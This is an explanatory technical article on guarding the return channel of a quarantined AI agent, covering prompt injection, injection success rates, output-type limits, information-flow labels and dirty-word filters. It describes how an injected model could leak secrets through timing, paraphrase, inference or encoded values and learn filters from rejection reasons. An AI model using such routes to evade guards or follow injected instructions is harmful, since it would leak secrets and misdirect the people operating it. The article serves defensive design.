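# Human and automatic release review for the outputs of a quarantined AI agent

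## Why a quarantined AI agent needs a checked way out

An AI agent is an AI model that plans and carries out steps using software tools. It can search files, run programs and draft messages, and it uses the result of one step to choose the next. Organisations use agents to read material that staff have no time for, and much of it comes from strangers. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone hides instructions in a document, web page or message and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. The operator's instructions and the stranger's document reach the model as one stream of text, with nothing to reliably mark which words have authority. A model that is following hidden instructions is called an injected model.

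One response is to quarantine the agent in an enclave, an isolated group of systems where it can read untrusted material without touching anything important. An injected model can do little harm there. But the agent is of little use if its findings never reach the people who could act on them. So the enclave needs a return channel, which is the path outputs take to leave, including all the checks along it. The channel often leads to a privileged system, one outside the enclave that can act with serious effect, such as a network controller or a weapons system.

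Release review is the automatic and human checking of outputs on the return channel. It has to guard against two dangers. The output may contain secrets that the receiving side should not have, or it may contain an attacker's instruction, which then reaches the privileged system with a person's approval.

### One document in, one output out

A military team that operates a network might use an AI agent inside an enclave to read outside reports. When a security bulletin arrives about a flaw in a make of router, a machine on the internet-facing side sends the file through a data diode, a device that physically lets data pass in only one direction. A common design puts a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with no fibre running back, so a fully compromised enclave cannot send back even an acknowledgement by that route. A receiving machine inside the enclave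 reassembles the file and stores it where the agent can open it.

The agent compares the bulletin with the enclave's inventory of the team's equipment. In its output, it reports that eleven routers have the flaw and recommends that the team turn off a certain service on them until a fix arrives. The output cannot leave the way the bulletin came in, so it goes to a guard, a trusted device that inspects each item at a boundary and passes, changes, holds or rejects it. The guard checks that the output has the expected form and compares its text with a dirty-word list, which contains words and patterns that suggest a text is unfit for release. If the guard finds no problem, the output goes to a release reviewer, the person with the authority to approve it for release or action. The reviewer reads the output, perhaps opens the bulletin too, and signs the output. A second one-way link carries the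 signed output to the operations network, where an engineer or a program enters the change into the network controller.

The diode worked throughout, but it only kept the enclave from sending anything straight back to the internet. It did not filter the bulletin's content, so a hidden instruction could pass through like any other text. A second link leading out also gives data a way to leave the enclave. If the operations network has any connection to the internet, an attacker could send instructions in through the diode and get secrets out through that network, with only the guard and the reviewer to prevent it.

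Engineers who connect classified networks knew about this problem before there were AI agents to quarantine. They call the more sensitive or trusted network the high side and the other the low side. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) lists among the basic threats an attacker on the low side who sends malicious software to the high side to make data leak back along the return path. A quarantined agent faces much the same threat from a bulletin with hidden instructions, which could make it leak data through its outputs. The centre also warns that a data diode without further enforcement is not enough to secure the connection between such networks.

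### Two rules about which way information may flow

Two models from the 1970s show why the return channel is hard to make safe. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed one of them at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that serves the US government, for computers shared by military users with different clearances. Their model gives each running program *s* and each file *o* a secrecy level, *L*. A program may read a file only if *L(s)* ≥ *L(o)*, as with ordinary clearances. It may write to a file only if *L(o)* ≥ *L(s)*, which bans write-down, the movement of information from a more secret domain to a less secret one.

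The ban holds even when the person running the program is trustworthy. Bell and LaPadula had in mind a program that does something its user does not know about, such as copying a secret file into a public one while appearing to work normally. A model hijacked by prompt injection is such a program.

A secrecy level in their model consists of a classification and a set of categories. One level is at least as high as another only if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. Two networks with the same classification can therefore have different secrecy levels. The Australian Cyber Security Centre treats the SECRET networks of two organisations as separate security domains. It also separates two SECRET networks within one organisation when one holds material for Australian eyes only and the other holds material that Australia may release to foreign partners.

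Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the model's rules in a 1977 report to protect integrity, which is roughly how much data deserves to be trusted. Each program and file gets an integrity level, *I*. A program *s* may read a file *o* only if *I(o)* ≥ *I(s)*, and may write to it only if *I(s)* ≥ *I(o)*. Low-integrity data then cannot influence a high-integrity system. Biba also described a looser version, in which a program may read anything, but after each read *I(s)* becomes the smaller of *I(s)* and *I(o)*. This version suits the enclave better, since the agent's job is to read low-integrity material. Once the agent opens the bulletin, everything it writes has the integrity of a stranger's text, including sentences that are true and useful, because the level depends on where a text came from and not on whether it is correct.

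Now apply both rules to the output about the eleven routers. Suppose that the enclave holds files too secret for the operations network. The output then moves down in secrecy, and it also moves up in integrity, from a place full of strangers' text to a system that reconfigures routers. Both rules forbid it. Other destinations give other results:

| Where the output goes | Secrecy rule | Integrity rule |
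|---|---|---|
| A less secret network that can act | Forbids | Forbids |
| An equally secret network that can act | Allows | Forbids |
| A less secret archive of untrusted text | Forbids | Allows |

The middle row is the easiest to get wrong. If the operations network has the same classification and categories as the enclave, there is no write-down, so a dirty-word list has no terms to flag and a reviewer trained only to look for secrets can approve every output in good faith. The integrity problem is still just as large. The phrase "high side" obscures this by treating "more sensitive" and "more trusted" as the same thing. The two do go together for most networks, but an enclave that holds secrets and reads strangers' documents is high in sensitivity and low in trust.

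Strictly following the two rules would close the return channel in the running case. Working systems make exceptions. Bell and LaPadula allowed for trusted subjects, which are programs that may write to a lower security level because someone has established that they will release only what they should. For integrity, David Clark and David Wilson proposed in 1987 that a certified procedure may take in untrusted data if it either makes the data valid or rejects it. The guard and the release reviewer together make both kinds of exception, and each kind needs a different justification.

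To approve a write-down, the reviewer must establish that the output contains nothing the receiving network is not allowed to have. Most, but not all, of the evidence is in the text itself. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data among valid data, so a system that handles complex data types can only reduce how much leaks this way. This is one argument for letting only narrow output formats leave the enclave.

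To approve a rise in integrity, the reviewer must establish that the action is right. The output is poor evidence for this, because the agent's explanation of why the team should turn off the service has the same low integrity as the recommendation, and a model compromised by prompt injection may have worded both to look routine. The reviewer needs evidence that did not pass through the agent, such as the router maker's own notice, fetched separately. A careful reading of the output alone can settle the first question fairly well, but it does little to establish whether the action is right.

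### From a device at the boundary to a pipeline

Equipment that joins networks of different secrecy or trust is usually called a cross domain solution, and its parts include guards and diodes. *Cross domain approach and architecture*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in May 2026, describes cross domain as an approach to understanding and reducing the risks in an organisation's data flows, from one end to the other. Buyers have often thought of it as a box at the boundary that makes the connection safe, but the NCSC writes that it is "not just a single appliance which sits between two networks". The guidance is for organisations that expect targeted attacks from people who can find or buy unknown flaws in deployed systems and chain several of them together. A single device is unreliable protection against such attackers, since it may have an unknown flaw of its own.

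The central idea of the NCSC's guidance is a pipeline. Digital Watch, in *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, describes it as a sequence of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones of trust. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, in *Cyber security* (2026), the guidance contains six new design principles, and the NCSC no longer recommends its earlier principles for new end-to-end architectures. Digital Watch reports that the NCSC will keep using the old principles in its assurance work for the medium term, and that new designs will gradually replace the older patterns for importing and exporting data. As of May, the practical templates had been promised but not published. The trade association techUK, in *Cross domain*, announced a 1 October session at which its members could help the NCSC shape the next stages of the work.

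The British guidance is partly a change of emphasis. The Australian Cyber Security Centre had already listed "sufficient protection in isolation" among the common misconceptions about cross domain solutions, and it advised organisations to block all flows by default and pass only data known to be good. The pipeline is still useful because designers can use it to examine what each stage adds to a return channel. In the router case, the format check gives some confidence that the receiving software can handle the output safely, and the dirty-word list gives some confidence about secrecy. Neither checks whether turning off the service is a good idea, so the reviewer has to judge that at the last stage before the output leaves.

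Accountability is a further reason for having a person there. The NCSC and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have also published joint guidance on AI agents. According to Osborne Clarke's summary, organisations should start by using agents only for discrete, low-risk tasks and remember that a human remains accountable for what an agent does. Sending recommendations to a military network controller is far from low-risk, so it matters a good deal who approved each one.

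### How often injection succeeds

In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against coding agents. Anthropic, which makes one of those agents, Claude Code, commissioned the evaluation. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automatic check screens the agent's actions. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, and that an average of 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without it. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded in Auto-review mode and 19.03% in Full Access mode.

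The result of zero calls for some caution because Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the defences under test, as a determined attacker would. Ten runs of the same scenario are also not independent. If the 72 scenarios are treated as the sample, a result of zero is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with attacks working in up to about 4% of such scenarios. The comparison with Codex is also dated, because OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published.

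Newer reports are less reassuring. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*, describes a researcher whose targeted attack worked on Claude Code up to 80% of the time. In *FrontierBreach*, the security vendor PromptArmor claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, though the company sells protection and so has an interest in this finding. The success rate evidently depends on who is attacking and how hard they try, so a designer who expects a capable attacker cannot assume it is zero.

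### The running example in figures

The military enclave is the running example, and all its figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The enclave returns 400 outputs a day to the network-operations team. Of every 10,000 outputs, or 25 days' work, five leak secrets, five others carry an attacker's instruction, and the remaining 9,990 are harmless. Leaks are possible because the enclave holds some files that the team's network isn't allowed to have. Some of the leaks may be accidents, in which the agent quotes a secret file because it seemed relevant.

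The Trajectory Labs rates indicate how many attacks it would take to produce the second five. Suppose that each output comes from one outside report. If one report in a hundred carried an attack and 5% of attacks worked, close to the rate for Codex in Auto-review mode, 10,000 reports would yield five injected outputs. If only 0.09% of attacks worked, more than half of the reports would have to carry an attack to yield five. The assumption of five is therefore pessimistic for a well-defended agent facing attacks not tailored to it, but it could be far too optimistic for an agent that a state's intelligence service has studied.

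On these figures, one output in a thousand is bad. A reviewer who reads all 400 outputs each day will see a bad one about every two and a half days, and one with an attacker's instruction about every five days. Without checks, the return channel would send the team 146,000 outputs in a year of daily operation, including 73 leaks and 73 instructions from an attacker.

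## Choosing what kinds of output may leave the enclave

The team that runs the enclave can restrict the form of the agent's output before the agent reads any bulletins. An agent that can return only "yes", "no" or "unclear" cannot pass text from an untrusted bulletin to the operations network, even if that text has manipulated the agent. But it also cannot say which routers have a flaw, or explain why. Each less restrictive type of output makes the agent more useful, but also gives the privileged side more content that it cannot check without trusting the model.

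### A choice from a fixed menu

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a quarantined reader that returns one of three words. L3M is software for running AI agents, written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. In the paper's example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can write, so any report may contain a planted instruction. The agent never opens a report itself. It calls a small program, which fetches the page and gives it to a fresh second model with no project files or network access. The program sends that model one question, such as whether the report describes a new fault in a certain component. It then reduces the reply to "yes", "no" or "unclear" and returns only that word to the agent.

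Even if the page has completely taken over the second model, the agent that acts can verify that it received one of the three words, but not that the word is true.

A menu also limits how much information an output can carry. A choice among *n* options carries at most log₂(*n*) bits, and it carries that much only when all the options are equally likely. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. With three words on the menu, the limit is log₂(3), or about 1.585 bits. An injected model can therefore use one word to send out at most 1.585 bits of a secret, and the page it read can steer the receiving agent by at most the same amount. Later processing on the receiving side cannot increase the amount leaked, because it cannot add information about the secret that the message did not contain.

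All this assumes that the receiving side observes only the word. Eisenach and colleagues require that the timing and failures of a call reveal nothing more, and their program turns a crash, a timeout or any unexpected reply into "unclear". If the operations network could distinguish a missing answer from the three words, there would be four outcomes and a limit of 2 bits. If the network instead recorded the second of a minute in which an answer arrived, sixty arrival times and three words would make 180 outcomes, or about 7.5 bits, nearly five times as much as the word alone. Releasing answers on a fixed schedule removes that extra capacity.

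Limiting the agent to a menu of answers protects large files well but short secrets rather poorly. In the running example, 400 three-way answers a day carry at most 400 × log₂(3), or about 634 bits (79 bytes). That is enough for two 256-bit encryption keys. An attacker who controlled 162 of the day's answers and could read them at the other end could extract one key.

A menu requires someone to know the question in advance, so an agent limited to one cannot report a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Menus suit sorting tasks, such as picking out the bulletins that concern the team's equipment.

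### Numbers and records

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let four types of value pass from a quarantined model to a privileged one: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. They ban free text but consider these types safe because an instruction needs text, which a number doesn't contain, and because the designer has vetted every option on the list. Several values may be passed together as a record, but lists of values must stay short, since a long enough list of numbers could spell out a message.

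Those rules target prompt injection, and a return channel that must also stop leaks needs a stricter rule. Jacob and colleagues accept any whole number, but a whole number with enough digits can encode an entire file. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the format of a result before a model reads anything untrusted, and it rejects unbounded numbers along with free text. The capacity of a bounded number is easy to calculate. If the team has 500 routers, a count of affected routers has 501 possible values and carries at most about 9 bits. The operations network can check the range, and if it keeps its own inventory, it can repeat the count.

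The case studies of Jacob and colleagues give an idea of how much an agent can do with such a channel. In their shopping agent, a quarantined model reads each customer review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The buying agent sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. It can use these to avoid a badly reviewed product, but it can't learn details such as that the plug doesn't fit British sockets. Jacob and colleagues report that all injection attacks on this agent and two others stopped working, but they exclude attacks that only mislead with false information, so a dishonest review may still get a score of 10.

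A useful record for the router team might contain the router model (one of 64), the service concerned (one of 32), a recommended action (one of four) and an urgency (one of four). These fields carry 6, 5, 2 and 2 bits, or 15 in total, so 400 records a day carry 6,000 bits. The operations network can check that the team owns that model and that the model runs that service. It can then look up the eleven routers itself.

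If the agent listed the eleven routers, the list alone could carry 500 bits, because each of the 500 routers is either on it or off it. That is 33 times as much as the whole short record, yet the list would seem more helpful and look like ordinary data. Designers can avoid this by leaving out whatever the privileged side already knows or can look up.

None of these checks catches a false value of the right form. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account. An agent that follows the correct plan of paying the invoice still pays the attacker. In the router case, a well-formed record might recommend turning off the service that keeps two bases connected. Kravchenko and colleagues state that their format check limits a value's shape and size but does not establish that the value is true. Whoever deploys the system must decide separately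 whether to treat the value as trusted. Passing the check also does not make the value less secret.

### Free text, code and commands

One page of 2,000 characters from a 96-character alphabet can carry 2,000 × log₂(96), or about 13,170 bits. Three-way answers at 400 a day would take nearly three weeks to carry that much. A normal page of English carries far less because much of it is predictable, but an injected model need not write normal English.

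Free text can carry what the narrower types leave out, including unexpected findings and the reasons for a recommendation, but the privileged side can verify very little of it. A guard can check the length, the characters and the presence of listed words, but these checks cannot establish that a page contains no instructions or disguised secrets. If another AI model reads the page on the operations network, prompt injection can happen again there, next to the network controller.

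One compromise is to let a privileged model handle text that it cannot read. In the calendar agent that Jacob and colleagues built, the planner sees proposed meeting times from a fixed list, but the meeting description is in a sealed variable, which the planner copies into the calendar without reading. This protects the planner but not the person who eventually reads the description, and it does nothing to prevent leaks.

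Code and commands can carry as much information per page as other text, and the receiving system executes them. A check can confirm that a command is well formed and on a permitted list. L3M has a stronger check for programs that agents write for their own use: each program must declare which powers it needs, and L3M rejects it if it exceeds its author's own powers. This check can keep a program off the network, but Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that none of their theorems shows that a patch is correct.

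Often the code doesn't have to leave. In the third case study by Jacob and colleagues, a quarantined model reads a bug report and returns only the type of bug, its likely extent, and the files and line numbers to look at. A separate agent that has never seen the report then writes the repair on a clean copy of the code. More simply, the router team could keep command templates on the operations network and use them to turn an approved record into a command. The team would lose little on routine changes, but an engineer would have to write the command for an unusual repair by hand.

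### Why a few bits can do great harm

Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, define contamination as how much a person who sees only a program's trusted inputs and outputs can learn about its untrusted inputs. On average over many runs it is

*C* = *I*(*U*in ; *T*out | *T*in),

where *U*in is the untrusted input, *T*out the trusted output and *T*in the trusted input. The expression *I*(*A* ; *B* | *C*) is the mutual information, which measures how many bits *A* and *B* reveal about each other to someone who already knows *C*. In one of their examples, a program takes one random trusted bit and one random untrusted bit, and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A user who knows the trusted bit can work out the untrusted one from the output, so the contamination is exactly one bit.

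The same formula measures leakage if "secret" replaces "untrusted" and "public" replaces "trusted". A menu of *n* options therefore limits both dangers on the return channel to log₂(*n*) bits. For a series of outputs, the sum of the separate amounts is an upper limit, and the actual total may be lower. For example, someone who learns one bit of an input, and then receives that bit again together with a new one, knows two bits, not three.

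Contamination measures how much untrusted information gets through, regardless of what the user then does with it. A long page of a stranger's chatter could contain thousands of bits of contamination and harm nobody, but even a tiny amount can be dangerous. In the running example, suppose the agent answers "yes" or "no" to whether the team should turn off a service at once, and the right answer is always "no". Injected models answer "yes" in five of every 10,000 outputs. Each answer then carries only about 0.006 bits on average, or 2.5 bits for a whole day's outputs. The channel is almost perfectly clean by this measure, yet any one of those five answers could disconnect a base.

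A limit on bits is worth having to protect secrets, because large secrets need many bits. To limit harmful actions, the designer should look at each option on the menu and ask what would happen if an attacker chose it. If the menu offers "an engineer should read this bulletin" in place of "turn off the service", a false "yes" wastes an hour, but a false "no" could still hide a real flaw, as Eisenach and colleagues note about their three-word reader.

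### Separating the planner and labelling the data

Limiting output types is half of the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern uses two large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model that agents use. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model with no tools reads that text and returns values. An enclave with a narrow return channel applies the same idea to whole networks.

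CaMeL, a 2025 system, extends the pattern. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request before any model reads untrusted material. An interpreter then runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever the program needs something read. Hidden instructions cannot add a step to the program, but they can change the values its steps use, as with the bank account in the invoice. So CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks a policy before each tool call.

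This kind of record-keeping is called information-flow control. Kravchenko and colleagues give each value a label (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people who may read it and *t* is its level of trust. When an agent combines two values, the result has the label

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, min(*t*₁, *t*₂)).

Only people who may read both values may read a result that combines them, and the result is only as trustworthy as the less trusted of the two. Suppose the equipment inventory is trusted and readable by the enclave's staff and the network team, while the bulletin is untrusted and readable by anyone. A recommendation based on both is untrusted, and only the staff and the network team may read it. If the agent also consults a file reserved for the enclave's staff, the network team may no longer read the recommendation. These are the Bell–LaPadula and Biba rules, applied to individual values instead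 of to programs and files.

Combining labels can only make them stricter, so an agent that has read one untrusted page can soon do little. Girrens and Wang tested label enforcement on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks and injection attacks. Enforcing labels reduced the success rate of the attack they tested to zero. It also cut the share of tasks their agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because the checks rejected plans in which an untrusted result fed into a more trusted action. A recommendation to reconfigure routers based on an outside bulletin would be a plan of this kind.

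Kravchenko and colleagues partly avoid this drawback by letting a disposable copy of the agent read the untrusted page. The copy returns a value in the agreed format, and the main agent keeps its own label if the people who deployed it have decided to trust such values. In 1,320 test episodes no attack succeeded, and the agent completed between 64% and 91% of its tasks, depending on the model and the test. These results depend on the policies written for the tests, and a badly chosen policy would give much less protection even with the same formal checks.

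### What the formal work of 2026 proves

Labels protect only what the tracking covers. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out two gaps in CaMeL. It updates labels only for the steps a program takes, although a skipped step can also reveal a secret. Its interpreter also runs inside a retry loop that has no labels. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit, and the loop lets an attacker collect such bits repeatedly.

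In response, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every operation passes labels on. They proved that all programs in it, including agents that write and run their own code, have a property called noninterference. Roughly, this means that changing secret inputs cannot change public outputs, and changing untrusted inputs cannot change trusted outputs. They checked the proof in Lean. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, only two of 1,296 attacks on their agent succeeded.

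The theorem does not cover information that leaks through whether a program finishes, which is one reason to hide failures as L3M's reader does. The language also has an explicit command for raising a value's level of trust, because useful agents need one. Garby and colleagues proved that using this command does not weaken the protection of secrets. This formalizes the point that approving an output's integrity and approving its secrecy are separate decisions. The proof does not establish when raising trust is justified, so on the return channel the release reviewer decides.

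Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, uses a different standard. An agent is relatively secure if an attacker cannot use injection to distinguish any secrets that an otherwise identical agent, one that never obeys injected instructions, would not also let the attacker distinguish. Using the proof assistant Isabelle, Dongol applied this standard to three dual-LLM agents that handle a user's private notes and an attacker's email:

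- Without labels, the quarantined model can quote the notes in its answer, and the agent sends them to the attacker.
- With labels, the agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves. But every reply draws on the notes, so the monitor refuses the honest replies too.
- In the last design, the agent sends a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both digits are public, so they pass the label check, and the choice between them still reveals something about the notes.

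CaMeL has a strict mode intended to prevent the leak in the last design, which Dongol leaves for future work. The labelled agent also leaks if the attacker can see the contents of refused requests. The router team's guard should therefore not send details of a rejected output to the network that was due to receive it.

Dongol's proofs do not cover injections that make an agent act without leaking anything, which is half of the problem on a return channel. Some cover an attacker who can see when each of the agent's steps happens, but none measures how much information leaks. Suppose, for example, that an honest agent lets an attacker guess a secret and replies only "right" or "wrong". An injected agent that sends the whole secret still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could already have told any two secrets apart with a suitable guess. A team that relied on this standard would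 need a separate limit on the channel's capacity.

The theorems in L3M are narrower still, covering only individual checks in the software. Eisenach and colleagues say they have no safety theorem for a whole session. Their argument for the limit of log₂(3) bits relies on assumptions about timing and failures that the software itself does not guarantee.

### Output types for the router team

The team can use several output types at once and reserve the wider ones for cases that need them. The table is based on 500 routers, the record described above and fixed release times.

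| Output | Most that one can carry | What the operations network can check itself | Harm that remains | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this bulletin concern our equipment?" (yes, no or unclear) | 1.6 bits | The word is on the menu | A missed flaw or a wasted hour | Use for sorting all bulletins |
| Number of affected routers, 0 to 500 | 9 bits | The range, and the count against its own inventory | A wrong sense of urgency if nobody recounts | Allow |
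| Record of model, service, action and urgency | 15 bits | Every field is on its list, and the model runs the service | A valid but harmful change | Use for recommendations, and have the reviewer check each against the maker's notice |
| One page of free text | 13,170 bits | Length, characters and listed words | Leaked secrets, a misled engineer | Allow on request, for a person to read, from an agent that has opened no restricted files |
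| One page of code or commands | 13,170 bits | Form, and whether each command is permitted | Leaked secrets, and direct control of the routers | Refuse, and build commands from approved records |

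## Setting up the automatic guard and its dirty-word list

The guard can check the router team's narrow output types field by field, but a page of free text has to go through several filters, which work properly only in a certain order.

Guards usually check incoming data for malicious content and outgoing data for secrets. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a separate path for each direction, each with its own arrangement of filters. The return channel needs both sets of filters because its outputs go to a system that is less secret but more trusted than the one they came from.

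### The order of the filters

GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), part of the security manual for New Zealand's government, lists nine techniques for finding suspicious data. (GCSB is the Government Communications Security Bureau, the country's signals intelligence agency.) They are virus scans, keyword searches, inspection by a person, and checks of a file's extension, type, format, value ranges, metadata and secrecy marking. GCSB does not put them in sequence, but this order would suit the router team:

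| Step | What the guard does with a page of text | If the page fails |
|---|---|---|
| File type and structure | Confirms from the file's contents that its type and size are permitted, and scans it for viruses | Reject |
| Conversion | Rewrites the page as a new plain-text file | Reject |
| Metadata and hidden content | Removes author names, comments and file properties | Hold if anything unexpected turns up |
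| Protective marking | Compares the secrecy marking with what the operations network may receive | Reject if too high, hold if missing |
| Keyword search | Compares the text with the dirty-word list | Hold |

The guard checks the file's type first because every later filter has to open the file, and a malformed file can exploit a flaw in the software that opens it. GCSB advises configuring the guard to unpack archives, run each extracted file through the same filters, and block whatever it cannot inspect.

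Conversion comes before the searches because a keyword filter can only find words it can read. Conversion is also safer than cleaning the original file, and GCSB ranks it higher, because cleaning keeps as much of the original as possible while conversion separates the content from its format. For example, turning a PDF into plain text discards any program embedded in the PDF. The Australian guidance puts the detailed structure check after conversion, when the guard has a simple, known format to examine. The team can check structure twice, with a rough check at the start and a strict one on the new file.

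The guard should run its keyword search on the metadata it removes as well as on the content it keeps. Otherwise, it could delete a secret from a file's properties and release the file without anyone learning that something in the enclave had put the secret there.

The order helps only if no data can skip a step. *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture*, by Heckman, Schell and Reed, describes an assured pipeline, in which each process can receive data only from the one before it and send data only to the one after it. Biba's integrity rules enforce this. Each storage area between two filters has its own integrity category, and the operating system refuses writes from programs without that category. An ordinary program therefore cannot put an unsearched page into the queue that follows the keyword filter.

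After its checks, the guard passes, holds or rejects the output. Rejection suits failures that a person could not resolve by reading the output, such as a malformed file, while holding suits failures that depend on context. GCSB requires suspicious data to stay blocked until a trusted source other than its originator has reviewed and approved it. Here the originator is the agent, so a person, not the agent, must decide whether to release held output. The guard should also withhold its reasons from the agent, since a model compromised by prompt injection could use them to learn what the dirty-word list contains.

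Control AC-4 in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers information flow. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces NIST's comment that enhancements 3 to 32 are mainly for cross domain equipment such as guards. Several of these enhancements match steps in the table. Enhancement 8, which myctrl.tools reproduces, covers filters for structure, such as file length, field size and file type, and filters for content, such as specific words, value ranges and hidden content. Enhancement 4 requires the system to stop encrypted data from bypassing these filters, for instance by decrypting or blocking it. According to *AC-4 Information Flow Enforcement*, NIST extends the term "encryption" to encoded data that the filters do not recognise.

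Enhancement 15 is the closest to a dirty-word list. As quoted in SPARTA's *AC-4(15)*, it requires the system to examine transfers between security domains for unsanctioned information and prohibit the transfer of any it finds. NIST leaves each organisation to define what is unsanctioned, so a guard can comply fully with the control while using a poor list.

### Who writes the secrecy marking

The marking check is quick and strict, and GCSB requires it for every data export at every classification. Under the US marking rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a document's overall marking is the highest level of any portion in it, so a guard can also check that the overall marking matches the highest portion marking.

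All this depends on the labels being correct. *Information sharing across security domains* (Nordbotten, Mancini and colleagues, 2015), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), found that if they are, a guard that relies on labels protects much better than a simpler filter against an insider or malicious software trying to send data out. Cryptography can prove who attached a label and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the label was correct in the first place, which Nordbotten and colleagues call the more fundamental problem.

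An AI agent makes this worse if it writes its own markings, because an injected model can mark anything as fit for release. Nordbotten and colleagues name two grounds for trusting a label, a document's content and its origin. The enclave can use origin, as information-flow labels do. The software that opens files for the agent logs each one and gives the output the strictest marking among them. This method also catches paraphrased secrets, because it doesn't depend on wording. But it restricts harmless outputs as well, so the team accepts free text only from an agent that has opened no restricted files.

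Restricted material can still get through if someone has given it too low a marking. *Data Leakage Prevention for Secure Cross-Domain Information Exchange* (Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2017) describes catching such mislabelled data as the purpose of a guard's dirty-word list.

### Building and maintaining the list

The team's list has to cover anything in the restricted files that the operations network is not allowed to have. The obvious entries are phrases from secrecy markings, codenames of projects and exercises, and names of people and places that appear only in restricted files. Patterns can cover items with a fixed form, such as the serial numbers of a certain radio model. The owners of the restricted files should supply the terms, because the staff who run the guard may not know which words reveal restricted information.

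The list needs regular changes. Tenable's *Configuration of Security Policy Filters* quotes an older version of NIST's enhancement 11, whose example of configuring a filter is administrators changing the dirty-word list to reflect a change in security policy. An entry without a recorded owner, reason and review date tends to stay on the list for ever, because nobody can say whether it is safe to delete. Before adding a term, the team can test it on the last 10,000 outputs. If a proposed codename appears in 300 of them, it is an ordinary word in this line of work and needs a narrower pattern, perhaps one that also requires a second word nearby.

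The dirty-word list is a secret document because it names the projects the team most wants to hide. The Australian guidance advises managing equipment like the guard from the high side or over a separate connection, and dividing the work so that no one person can change the whole system.

### How a word list fails in both directions

Suppose a restricted exercise has the codename Sentinel. Several security products have the same word in their names, so the guard will hold honest reports about flaws in those products. If the team deletes the word from the dirty-word list to stop the false alarms, the guard may miss outputs that reveal the codename.

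*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often this happens. In a test on mostly artificial documents, a set of 48 text patterns wrongly flagged about 13% of 250 safe documents. Some of the flagged documents were tutorials with dummy passwords. The patterns found 84% of the documents that contained passwords or access keys, but none of the confidential military and business texts. The second result is not a fair test of a dirty-word list, because the set was built for things like card numbers and contained no military terms.

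Paraphrase causes the opposite failure by letting secrets past the list. A page that mentions "next month's exercise in the north" gives away much of the secret without the word "Sentinel". Human leakers have to make an effort to reword what they copy, but an AI agent routinely summarises, so even an accidental leak may contain none of the listed words. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that dirty-word filtering alone will not stop a deliberate attempt to get data out.

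Inference is even harder to catch. The agent might recommend on Monday that nobody restart the routers at a certain base before the 14th, and report on Tuesday that the same base will need twice its normal capacity from the 12th. Each is reasonable network advice, but someone who reads both can guess when the exercise starts. A guard that inspects one item at a time would find nothing wrong with either. Heckman and colleagues make the related point that releases from a more secret network often need human review because in many cases no algorithm can reliably establish that a text contains nothing sensitive.

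### Lists that a machine learns

Norwegian researchers, many of them at FFI, have tried to improve on the handmade list. Engelstad, Hammer and colleagues (2015), in *Advanced Classification Lists (Dirty Word Lists) for Automatic Security Classification*, describe the lists in use as simple and manually configured. They used machine learning to build the list from documents whose classification was already known. In a common form of this method, each word *j* gets a weight *w*ⱼ, which is positive if the word is typical of secret documents and negative if it is typical of public ones. The guard then calculates a score for each output,

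*S* = *b* + Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ,

where *x*ⱼ measures how prominent word *j* is in the output and *b* is a constant. It holds the output if *S* is above a chosen threshold. "Sentinel" next to the name of a software company might then score low, while "Sentinel" next to a place name and a date scores high.

A learned list can easily run to thousands of words, too many for anyone to check. Engelstad and colleagues therefore forced the method to discard nearly all of them and keep a list short enough for a person to read. A short list matters because the guard's owner has to be able to explain why the guard released something.

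Hammer, Kongsgård and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic security classification by machine learning for cross-domain information exchange*, called their results promising as an aid to people who assign labels. The clearest error figure comes from related work by Yazidi and colleagues, which Sariçiçek and Dener (2026) summarise in *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large*. Yazidi's group deleted explicit security keywords from 2,884 documents about geopolitical conflicts and compared ten learning methods on them. The best method was right more than 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't separate missed secrets from false alarms, a distinction that matters for a guard.

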